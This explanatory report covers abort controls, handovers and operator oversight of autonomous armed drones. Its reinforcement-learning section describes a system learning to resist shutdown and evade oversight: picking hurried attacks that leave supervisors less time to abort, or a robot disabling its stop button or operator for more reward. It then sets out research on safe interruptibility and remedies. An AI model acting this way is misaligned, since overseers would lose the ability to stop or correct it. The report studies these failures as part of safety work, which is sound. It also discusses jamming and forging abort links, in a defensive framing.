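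A watchdog timer protects against software freezes. The main program has to reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it misses a reset, the timer puts the system into a safe state. The Department of Defense's handbook requires the timer to be independent of the processing it monitors. Otherwise a frozen program could stop its own watchdog. The timer can't detect a program that is attacking the wrong aircraft but otherwise working normally, because that program still resets it on schedule.

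It also helps if an abort can remove something the attack needs, instead of relying on the targeting software to stop. The two documents say that a function needing several safety-critical signals, such as arming and releasing an air-launched weapon, must not receive all of them from one place in the computer. If a separate unit supplies one of the signals, the abort can withdraw that signal even if the targeting software doesn't respond. Designers still have to look for less visible shared parts, such as a power supply or antenna, because two separate computers that rely on one antenna will both miss the command if it breaks.

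A "battle short" could also disable the abort. Some military equipment has this setting, which bypasses safety cut-outs so that a damaged system can keep fighting. The guidance permits it if nobody can activate it by accident or without authorisation, and requires engineers to analyse which conditions it can safely override. Bypassing a temperature limit to save a ship may be reasonable, but bypassing the supervisor's abort makes much less sense, because the supervisor needs it most in combat.

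Code that handles failures should also be tested more than it usually is. The Department of Defense's handbook cites a case study of a fault-tolerant switching system in which about two-thirds of the failures caused by design faults came from the part that detected and handled errors. Abort software is similarly prone to design faults because it runs rarely, and usually when something else has already gone wrong.

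### When interruptions change what software learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. An abort usually means less reward, so the program may learn to behave in ways that make aborts less likely.

Suppose developers train an aircraft's software in a simulator, with a supervisor who can abort attacks. A careful approach earns 10 points if completed and nothing if aborted, but it is slow, and the supervisor aborts it 40% of the time, so it averages 6 points. A hurried approach earns only 8 points if completed, but the supervisor has time to abort just 5% of attempts, so it averages 7.6. Training will therefore teach the software to use the hurried approach, which shortens the time available to abort, even though the careful approach scores higher when nobody interrupts.

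A program can learn to prevent an abort without understanding what an abort is. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learning robot could discover by exploration that locking a door or disabling the operator leads to longer trials and more reward, even if it is unaware of the stop button. Switching off learning when somebody presses the button doesn't solve this, because the robot still earns less reward in that trial than it would have without the interruption.

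Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong formalised the problem in 2016, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out their definition. A program is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward with no further interruptions. In the example above, a safely interruptible program would eventually choose the careful approach.

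Whether a program meets this definition depends partly on how it learns. Suppose the best next step after some action is worth 10 points, but an interruption forces a different step worth nothing. The Q-learning method calculates the action's value from the best step available, so it still records 10. Sarsa, a related method, uses the step that actually followed and records zero, so repeated interruptions lower its estimate of the action's value. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the program's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes them.

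The mathematical guarantee holds only if the program explores enough to learn what happens without interruptions, so a person can't be allowed to interrupt it every time. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the chance that an interruption takes effect approaches certainty only as learning continues. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not with a live missile, where an abort command would sometimes do nothing. The guarantee also describes the result of unlimited practice, so it doesn't guarantee how an aircraft will behave after a few months of training.

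In a small experiment, *Parenting* (2019) tested a possible way to keep a program from learning to avoid interruption. The program had to cross a grid in which one square had a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the trial. Pressing a button removed that square, so a program rewarded only for speed would learn to press it. The researchers instead trained the program on the choices of a "parent", who compared clips of its behaviour and never favoured avoiding interruption. After 50 choices, the program didn't press the button in any of 100 trials.

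The remedy works because the parent can recognise avoidance, which is easy with a button on a tiny grid. An instructor reviewing air combat, however, might see the hurried approach as good flying. A better check would compare the aircraft's behaviour with and without a supervisor who can abort. If it attacks noticeably faster when a supervisor can abort, the developers have reason to suspect the training.

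An air force could freeze the software before it enters service, so that it no longer learns from aborts in combat. But the software would keep any behavior it learned in the simulator, and retraining it on records of real flights could let aborts influence its behavior again. If aborts were left out of the training, the software wouldn't be trained to fly safely after one. The developers of the American drones haven't said publicly how they handle these problems.

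### Safeguards that watch the learned software

The abort shouldn't depend on the learned software responding correctly, however it was trained. A runtime safeguard is a separate, simpler program that checks the learned software's commands during flight and blocks those that break a rule. It then hands control to a separately tested basic controller, which flies the aircraft to a safe state. Engineers can examine a few dozen explicit rules far more thoroughly than a learned policy. The F-16 fighter already has a similar system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

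The safeguard also has limited time to act. If an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second needs four seconds to turn away from a boundary, the safeguard must act while the aircraft is at least a kilometre away. Acting later would not keep the aircraft from crossing the boundary, and acting much earlier would interrupt safe manoeuvres.

Before release, a safeguard could check that the authorisation is current, that the target is inside the permitted airspace and that nobody has sent an abort. NASA requires comparable checks before safety-critical commands run. The Department of Defense's guide for uncrewed systems also allows a software controller to rescind an authorisation, so a safeguard could be given authority to cancel an attack. But like the directive's limits on time and area, the safeguard can't detect that a target has been mislabelled unless it has separate evidence about the target.

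The switch to the backup can also fail. The Department of Defense's handbook describes the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter with several computer channels and an analogue backup. On its 44th flight, each channel flagged the others as failed. The backup didn't take over because the designers hadn't anticipated two channels failing at once. A runtime safeguard needs testing under unusual combinations of faults, because that is when people will rely on it.

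### What a mistaken abort costs

An attack that is easy to stop is also easy to stop by mistake. Suppose an automatic abort catches 90% of wrong attacks and mistakenly stops 5% of sound ones. If 10 attacks in 1,000 are wrong, it will stop nine of those and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Roughly five aborts in six will be mistakes, even though the abort is fairly accurate. Crews who notice this may start switching the abort off.

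Whether 50 lost attacks are worth nine prevented mistakes depends on the stage and the target. Before release, a false abort may lose only a few seconds, so weak evidence should be enough to stop. After release, it wastes a missile, which is still a small loss compared with an airliner. A false abort does much more harm when the target is a missile heading for a crowded ship. The Department of Defense recognises this trade-off in its autonomous-weapons directive, which defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

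The first attempt to launch the space shuttle Columbia shows how a safety feature can cause a false stop. The Department of Defense's handbook reports that the launch stopped 20 minutes before lift-off because of a timing fault between two versions of the software meant to back each other up. The fault had a one-in-67 chance of appearing each time the system powered up. Stopping was safe because the shuttle was still on the ground, but a weapon designer can't assume that stopping will be safe once a missile is in the air.

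People will also press abort by accident. NASA requires space systems to tolerate an inadvertent operator action even when another part of the system has already failed. For an uncrewed fighter, that means an accidental abort should leave the aircraft flying safely and able to attack again once a human consents again, without shutting down the engine or making every missile unusable. Separate controls for "stop this attack" and "stop all attacks" would limit the effect of a mistaken press, as long as a supervisor in a hurry can tell them apart.

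### An enemy on the abort channel

An abort channel gives the enemy something to attack. US Army slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, list enemy jamming and takeover of uncrewed systems among the safety concerns. A forged abort could make a missile harmless, while jamming could block a real abort and let a mistaken attack continue.

NATO's guidance requires software to prevent unauthorised interaction from "initiating or sustaining" a safety-related sequence. A narrow reading covers an enemy who starts or prolongs an attack, but not one who ends it. The American handbook uses similar wording but also lists aborting a launch as a safety-critical function, so forging an abort would count as initiating such a function without authorisation. Designers should take the broader reading, because a military that fears forged aborts has a reason to leave out the abort control.

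Authentication, which lets the weapon check who sent a command, is the main defence against forgery. Each command should also be valid only once, or an enemy could record a real abort and transmit it again later. The time budget should include the delay these checks add. The checks will also reject a real abort if a botched update leaves the aircraft and the supervisor's station with different keys, so crews should test the abort before take-off with the keys they will use in flight.

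Authentication can't stop jamming. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can protect every target, but if it continues, the human supervisor can no longer stop it. An air force could let a missile finish a short flight to a target that somebody has just checked, while requiring a weapon that searches for its own targets to stop when the link fails. The enemy could still defeat the searching weapon by jamming it, but the air force can plan for that loss and accept it more easily than a weapon that keeps choosing targets when nobody can call it off.

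## How should control pass between software and people?

After an abort, the same software may keep flying the aircraft, or a person on the ground or a pilot in another cockpit may take over. A transfer of control between any of them is a handover. For a few seconds during a handover, the people involved can disagree about who is flying the aircraft and what it will do next.

### What every handover has to settle

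In April 2006, an unarmed Predator B surveillance drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had locked up, so he switched control to the neighbouring one, which a second crew member normally used to run the camera. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine when the console was flying the aircraft and the camera's iris when it wasn't. The lever on the camera console was in the position that cuts off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist, which required him to match the controls before switching.

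It was clear at Nogales who was flying, but the console taking over sent a lever setting that nobody had meant as a command. A handover therefore has to establish who holds control, who has acknowledged the change, which commands stay in effect, and what the aircraft does during the change.

Pilots who share a cockpit settle the first two points aloud. One says "you have the controls", the other answers "I have the controls", and the first confirms. This is less reliable over a radio link because any message, including the final confirmation, can be lost without its sender knowing. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no number of extra acknowledgements can remove the doubt.

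A practical solution is for the aircraft to store the name of one controller, take flying commands only from that person and regularly transmit the name to everyone involved. Two operators might still disagree briefly about who has control, but the aircraft won't follow both. It should accept an abort from other operators too, because one who has just given up control may be the first to notice that the target is an airliner.

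Air forces have published little about their own rules for these aircraft. A cautious set might look like this.

| Transfer | Who has control until it is complete | A pending attack | The aircraft meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, from software to a person | The software | Ends before the transfer | Flies an agreed path |
| Emergency takeover | The person, as soon as the command arrives | Ends at once | Follows the person's commands |
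| Return to software | The person, until the software confirms its mode | Stays cancelled | Keeps to the path the person set |
| Between two operators | The first operator | Waits for the second operator's consent | Flies an agreed path |
| Lost link | The software, with no person in control | Ends if the weapon is still on board | Flies a route planned before take-off |

Transfer between two operators is the hardest because the second operator starts with the least information. In Boeing's MQ-28 test, an operator on the E-7A took control of the drone in flight. If an earlier operator had already authorised an attack, the new operator would have needed to know the target, the evidence for its label and the age of that evidence before letting the attack continue.

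### Planned transfers and emergencies

Industrial robots offer a good model for a planned transfer of control. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that tightens bolts in places such as nuclear facilities. The operator approves the result of each step before the next begins, and a supervising program puts the arm in a safe state before switching between automatic and manual control. The operator steers the arm with a stylus, which takes effect only when its orientation matches the robot's tool. A similar check at Nogales would have blocked the switch until the levers matched.

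In 20 trials, an experienced operator took over from a failed bolt driver and finished the job by hand 19 times. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, although the interface showed the arm's full posture. An operator who has just taken over may concentrate on the task and miss what the rest of the machine is doing.

In an emergency, such as when a drone is about to hit another aircraft, the drone's pilot has no time to match controls or approve a step, so one action should be enough to take over. The system can deal with mismatched controls in other ways, such as ignoring where a lever was left until the pilot moves it.

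A pilot who takes over one drone stops watching the others. The mixed-reality headset that Xu and colleagues tested for building inspections lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue their work, hold position or return home. All the displays mark the manually flown drone consistently. An early prototype automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers made the transition gentler.

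When a pilot takes manual control of one armed drone, the others can safely carry on only if they can't attack without consent. If they could attack unless somebody objected, the pilot's takeover of one drone would effectively remove the veto over the rest. The other drones should switch to requiring consent when the pilot starts flying by hand, and keep requiring it until the pilot chooses otherwise.

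### An old authorisation can survive a takeover

Suppose a supervisor authorises an attack, then takes manual control because the drone is flying too close to another aircraft. A minute later the supervisor hands control back to the software, assuming the attack is over. But if the takeover only paused the attack, the old authorisation is still in force and the software may fire. An abort that only pauses the firing sequence also leaves the authorisation in force.

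Taking manual control should therefore cancel any authorisation for a weapon that is still on the aircraft. The display should confirm the cancellation and show any missile already in flight. Under this rule, a pilot who only wanted to adjust the drone's course may cancel a sound attack. A separate command for small course changes would prevent most such cases while keeping the rule for a full takeover clear.

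"Manual" can also mean that the person controls only part of the aircraft. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots abort a take-off in a simulator. Thirteen didn't realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was still controlling thrust, so they didn't switch it off. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was just following the standard procedure. A drone's supervisor could similarly take over the flight path while the software kept control of the weapons. A single takeover command that covered both would be safer.

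### Mode error

Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, studied mistakes like these as mode errors, in which a person acts as if the machine were in another mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a later textbook chapter, describes this as a joint breakdown, because the user must lose track of the mode and the machine must respond differently to the same input in different modes. The levers at Nogales did different things in different modes.

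Early research on mode error dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods extended the idea to automation that can change modes by itself and then carry out a long series of actions. With such automation, a user can also make a mode error by doing nothing.

An Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after the pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. That close to the target, the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

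An uncrewed fighter with only three modes could have the same problem. In "hold", the software tracks targets but proposes nothing. In "propose", it suggests an attack and waits for consent. In "act unless vetoed", it suggests an attack and fires after 30 seconds if nobody objects. The problem could arise if the display used the same label for the last two modes.

| Actual mode | Label on the display | If the software finds a target and nobody responds for 30 seconds |
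|---|---|---|
| Hold | HOLD | It keeps tracking |
| Propose | ACTIVE | It keeps waiting |
| Act unless vetoed | ACTIVE | It fires |

A supervisor who sees "ACTIVE" can't predict what will happen after 30 seconds of silence. More training wouldn't help, because nothing on the display distinguishes the two modes. Memory wouldn't be reliable either if a "resume" button returned the aircraft from hold to its previous mode, because somebody else may have chosen that mode before the last handover.

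Separate labels would fix the display. Having resume always lead to "propose" would be better still, because it would also protect a supervisor who didn't read the label. Designers don't need a label for every internal difference, though. If the aircraft can hold by circling left or right and its weapons behave the same either way, a single label will keep the display simpler.

### Checking the machine against the operator's model

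Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann turned this kind of reasoning into a formal test in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The analyst first describes the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another, then describes what a user would believe about the machine, based on its display and training material. The analyst also lists the differences between states that matter for the task, then runs both descriptions through the same events and looks for mismatches.

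In the three-mode example, suppose the manual says the software waits for consent when the display shows "ACTIVE". The machine's description and the user's description both start in hold, and somebody presses resume. The machine returns to "act unless vetoed", but in the user's description the software now waits for consent. After a target appears and 30 seconds pass, the machine has fired but the software is still waiting in the user's description, so the analyst finds the fault before anyone has flown the aircraft.

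*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) used a computer to make such a comparison for every possible sequence of events. Its example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with nothing armed to replace it, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain stepped in.

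Rushby described the autopilot in a few simple rules and added a belief that a pilot might plausibly hold, that the altitude limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches it. A program searched the possible sequences and found one in which the belief was wrong. In a weapon system, the same search could look for any sequence that leaves the software free to fire while the operator believes it needs consent. For example, changing a patrol route might silently reset the mode.

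This method can find faults but can't show that there are none. Rushby acknowledges that nobody can directly read an operator's mental model, so the analyst has to assume a plausible one. His description also leaves out speeds and exact altitudes, and it lets the aircraft reach an altitude without first approaching it, which can produce false alarms. He argues that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system, which is a good reason to do such a search as well as testing.

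Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe formal verification results as proofs about a suitably scaled model of a system. Timing and continuous motion are especially hard to include in such a model. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* analyses the Tarom Flight 381 incident, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the crew. The case was difficult to analyse with model checking alone, so the researchers combined it with simulation.

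A learned policy would be harder still to verify, since it has far too many internal settings for a program to search. But the modes and authorisations around it can follow a small set of explicit rules, and the supervisor needs to predict those most. A proof about those rules would still assume that the supervisor looks at the display.

### How long does a takeover take?

Even a supervisor who knows the mode needs time to take over. The best evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they prompt the driver to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, noted that earlier research had focused on urgent takeovers and neglected planned ones, such as leaving a motorway. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's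 *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers occupied with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designing for the range of takeover times instead of the average. The range matters even more for aircraft because of their speed. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft covers about half a kilometre in 1.9 seconds, but more than six kilometres in 25.7 seconds.

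Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). On average, people took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device or doing another visual task. They responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to purely visual requests, which suggests that a change of colour on a tablet is not enough for a pilot looking out of the cockpit.

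These times apply only partly to uncrewed aircraft. A driver sits in the vehicle, feels it move and can see the road by looking up. A remote supervisor may have to work out which drone needs help, where it is and what it was doing, using information that arrives late. Fighter pilots who supervise drones must also fly their own aircraft. But they have much more training than ordinary drivers, and a drone in empty sky can often circle safely while it waits.

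The driving studies also measured how quickly people took control, not how quickly they could judge an attack. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without understanding why the car requested it, but a supervisor has to decide whether the target is the right one. In the studies where the car requested help, the driver also knew that a response was due. Software that has mislabelled an airliner has nothing to trigger such a request. The twenty-five-second figure therefore shows that responses can be slow, but it isn't a safe upper limit for a supervisor.

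### When the link makes the change

When an aircraft loses its link, it has to change modes without anyone offering or accepting control. Older aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact (Search, 2026, *A Rulebook for Surprises*), so the crew knows in advance what the aircraft will do. Newer software could probably find a better route than a fixed one, but other pilots and air traffic controllers have to keep clear of an aircraft that nobody can command, which is much easier if they know where it is going.

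The aircraft also needs a rule for deciding when it has lost the link. If it changes modes after every brief dropout, it might switch back and forth several times a minute. If it instead waits for ten seconds of silence, it stays in its old mode during that time, and the supervisor can't be sure which mode it is in. The aircraft shouldn't be able to start an attack during that wait.

A link can also fail in only one direction. The supervisor may still receive live video from an aircraft that can no longer receive commands, and so think everything is working. To reveal this, the aircraft can send back the number of the last command it received. If the number stops changing, the supervisor's station should show that the aircraft isn't receiving commands.

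Pagliara's robot arm follows its last instruction when communication fails, which is sensible for a machine that can come to rest. An aircraft needs a planned route instead, because holding its last heading at 250 metres per second would take it 30 kilometres in two minutes, perhaps over another country.

When the link returns, the aircraft should report its mode and wait for a person to accept control, instead of resuming what it was doing. The radio network may also have stored an attack order and delivered it late, which is as dangerous as a late approval. If every command had an expiry time, the aircraft could discard those that arrive too late.

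If the link fails during a handover between two operators, the aircraft's own record determines who has control. The first operator keeps control unless the aircraft recorded the second operator's acceptance before the link failed.

### A pilot in the cockpit and a pilot outside

In 2023, the US military tested software trained by machine learning on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take back control immediately, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the software's flying, but it provides little evidence about how well a takeover works in a close fight.

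The X-62A also had advantages that an uncrewed fighter lacks. Its safety pilots could feel the aircraft move, had no other aircraft to supervise and had their own controls in front of them. Disengaging the software gave control to a pilot who was already watching the fight. If a supervisor disengages the software on an uncrewed aircraft, a simpler autopilot has to fly it until the supervisor is ready to take over.

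In other tests, the supervisor has given orders to the software instead of operating the flight controls. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-to-Air Mission* describes a trial by Lockheed Martin's development arm in which software sent commands directly to the autopilots of training jets. An airborne battle manager gave the software orders through a touchscreen.

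Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, writes that during test flights of the YFQ-42A his job shifted "in a single keystroke" from pilot to something like a dog handler. The keystroke immediately changed who was flying, but he still had to learn how to supervise software whose behaviour could be both correct and unexpected.

On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had the simple task of staying within an area on a map at a set altitude and speed. It had to decide for itself which way to turn, and it made an inappropriate turn. Search then ordered the aircraft onto a planned heading, which reduced the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible collision. Giving an order with a predictable result is quicker than flying by hand, and easier for a person who may not yet understand what went wrong.

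### Should a supervisor stop what they didn't expect?

Despite that turn, Search argues that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits. He writes that the Air Force is paying for software that can find solutions people wouldn't think of, and that operators who reject everything they don't understand will lose that benefit. He wants a manual on supervising such software across different aircraft, because existing guidance doesn't teach operators to tell a clever action from a fault.

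Invented figures show why he has a point. Suppose the software goes wrong in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and behaves unexpectedly in nine of those 10. It also behaves unexpectedly in 198 (20%) of the 990 tasks it performs correctly. A supervisor who stopped every unexpected action would interrupt 22 correct actions for each fault caught. Some of those interruptions could be dangerous in combat, since a drone that turns unexpectedly may be avoiding a missile the supervisor hasn't seen.

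But by the same figures, the supervisor should stop at every surprise if missing a fault does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless interruption. In empty airspace, a missed fault might waste some fuel. Near another aircraft, it might cause a collision. While an attack is pending, it might kill the wrong people, and stopping before launch usually loses only a few seconds. A supervisor can therefore be much more tolerant of surprises on patrol than during an attack.

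Search's example suggests another limit on how much unexpected behavior a supervisor should tolerate. If one corner of a patrol area closes, the software may cut across instead of following the new boundary. A supervisor can reasonably accept an odd route that stays inside the permitted area, but should stop the aircraft if it is about to enter the closed corner, however efficient the route is. Search does not include target selection or weapon use among the tasks he expects the software to control one day. Unexpected flying can still affect an attack, because a sudden turn changes the intercept solution and may leave less time to abort.

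He proposes using simulators to map how reliably the software performs different tasks, and measuring how likely it is to behave in particular ways. These measurements would replace invented figures like the ones above. He acknowledges that they would hold only if training conditions matched live ones, and that even extensively trained software could fail because of a bug in its latest update. Until the Air Force has good figures for a particular situation, stopping is the better default whenever a surprise could affect a weapon or bring the aircraft close to people.

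### When should authority switch?

Search also wants the manual to account for how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage to give a drone only one command every five minutes. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) offers a mathematical way to include attention when deciding who should have control.

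They treat the person and the software as a team with one shared cost, which includes both poor control and the effort of switching. An override is worthwhile when the benefit of human control is at least

cost of taking over / probability that the person will intervene

If taking over carries a penalty of 3 units and the person intervenes half the time, each intervention must bring a benefit of at least 6 units to justify the switch. An attentive person intervenes more reliably, so a smaller benefit is enough.

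The paper tested the idea on a simulated quadcopter descending to a set altitude, averaging the results of 1,000 runs. Its method had a cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than the 43.2 for a simulated human in control throughout and 11% lower than the 45.6 for the software alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which these results don't support. A simpler rule that gave the human control whenever the quadcopter's error passed a fixed threshold had the highest cost, 55.3.

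The threshold result is a useful warning against handing control to a person just because the software is doing badly, since that may be when the person is least prepared. But the experiment used a formula with a fixed pattern of attention in place of a real person, and the task was to move up and down for three seconds, so it can't show when a fighter pilot should take over a drone.

The model also tends to leave the software in control for longer when the person is unlikely to intervene. That may be reasonable for holding an altitude, but with a weapon, a supervisor's inattention is a reason to suspend the software's permission to attack. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating the likelihood of intervention from past overrides and alerting the operator when it is too low. For a weapon, the estimate would need other evidence as well, because past overrides are as weak a guide to attention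 as a log of approvals.

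## Do operators notice when the software is wrong?

A supervisor who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to veto or abort an attack, however good the controls are. In experiments, people have often missed mistakes made by software, especially when the software was usually right or when they couldn't check the evidence themselves. They have also rejected correct advice, which can be just as dangerous.

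### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as approving an attack because the software recommended it. An operator may follow software they distrust because there is no time to check, or check software they trust because the rules require it.

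*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that two groups with similar stated trust in AI differed in how often they changed their answers after seeing advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On a questionnaire about trust in AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. Both groups also identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. After seeing the advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the public 23%. Some of that difference probably reflects skill, because the cadets were better at the task.

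In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is mildly encouraging, but people who follow advice too readily may not know they are doing it, so an air force can't learn how operators will behave just by asking how they feel about the software.

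Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would have helped. Both can occur whether the software labels an aircraft hostile or civilian.

| The software's label | If the operator follows it | If the operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile", correctly | Sound attack | Disuse: no attack on a real threat |
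| "Hostile", wrongly | Misuse: attack on the wrong aircraft | The operator prevents a mistake |
| "Civilian", correctly | No attack | Disuse: possible attack on an airliner |
| "Civilian", wrongly | Misuse: a hostile aircraft gets through | The operator prevents a mistake |

An operator can attack an airliner by accepting an incorrect label or by rejecting a correct civilian label. Debates about automated weapons usually concentrate on the first error.

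### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a mislabelled airliner. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the automation gave no alert, for example by missing a target's turn on to an airline route because an alarm failed to sound.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The simulator's instruments were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes.

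When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded about 59% of the time. Students who had only the instruments responded to about 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. These figures show that a person with an aid can be a much weaker check than the same person working alone. They cover only the aid's mistakes, so they don't show that pilots would be better off without one.

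In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong directions.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits and found that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Attempts in the study to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so an air force may not be able to make operators feel accountable by telling them they are responsible.

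Some of those pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that would have supported their decision. An operator who approved a wrong attack might therefore sincerely report checking a flight plan that never appeared on the display. Investigators would need a recording of the display as well as the operator's account.

Operators can miss software mistakes for reasons other than relying on the software too much. Alberdi (2009) reviewed errors with alerting systems, including a case study in health care, and argued that the term "over-reliance" can hide other causes and lead to the wrong remedy. For example, an operator may examine a faint radar return carefully and still misread it, and telling that operator to trust the software less wouldn't make the return clearer.

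### Losing the picture while monitoring

An operator who has lost track of the situation can also miss a mistake. Researchers call failing to monitor automation closely enough "complacency", though the term makes it sound too much like a character flaw. Watching a system that almost never fails is dull, and a supervisor with three other aircraft to monitor has good reason to look elsewhere.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, asked people to make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. Depending on the version, the program advised the person, made a choice that the person had to approve or could veto, or, under full automation, decided alone. When the program then failed and people had to decide for themselves, those with poorer situation awareness took longer.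 The problem was worst after full automation.

People who had used full automation still perceived the basic facts but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that they passively received the information instead of working through it. An operator who only saw the label appear on a track has to work out the reasons for it from the beginning, perhaps with 20 seconds left, whereas one who has already worked out why the track is probably hostile also knows which parts of that reasoning are weak.

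Keeping a person involved in the decision seems to help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared two versions of a simulated weapon-release task. One was fully automated, and in the other the computer located and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the release decision. This supports requiring consent, but responding faster doesn't necessarily mean judging correctly.

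### When targeting aids make mistakes

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested automated aids with eighteen participants, who matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

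Correct advice made people faster. When the 80% reliable aids were wrong, people's accuracy suffered more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the 60% reliable aids, mistakes by either type of aid reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations to let users inspect the underlying data. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it is better evidence for that general advice than for how reliable an aid must be to be useful.

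Mary Cummings (2004) raised a similar concern about military planning in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. Her work included software to help the US Navy redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In a test of a simplified decision aid, more automation didn't necessarily improve the operators' performance, and it could encourage automation bias. Designers can use a test like this to identify the danger early, but not to predict how often a trained crew would send a missile to the wrong target.

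Air traffic controllers have much more experience of judging tracks than most experimental volunteers, but imperfect automation can still impair their performance. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It seemed to fall slightly further when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms, though that difference was marginal.

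### Better routine performance, worse failures

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people's situation awareness declined and they performed worse after the automation failed.

The losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An uncrewed fighter's software crosses that line when it proposes an attack instead of only showing the supervisor a track and the evidence for the track's label. An air force may still choose to let software propose attacks, but test results from ordinary missions, where the software works, will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

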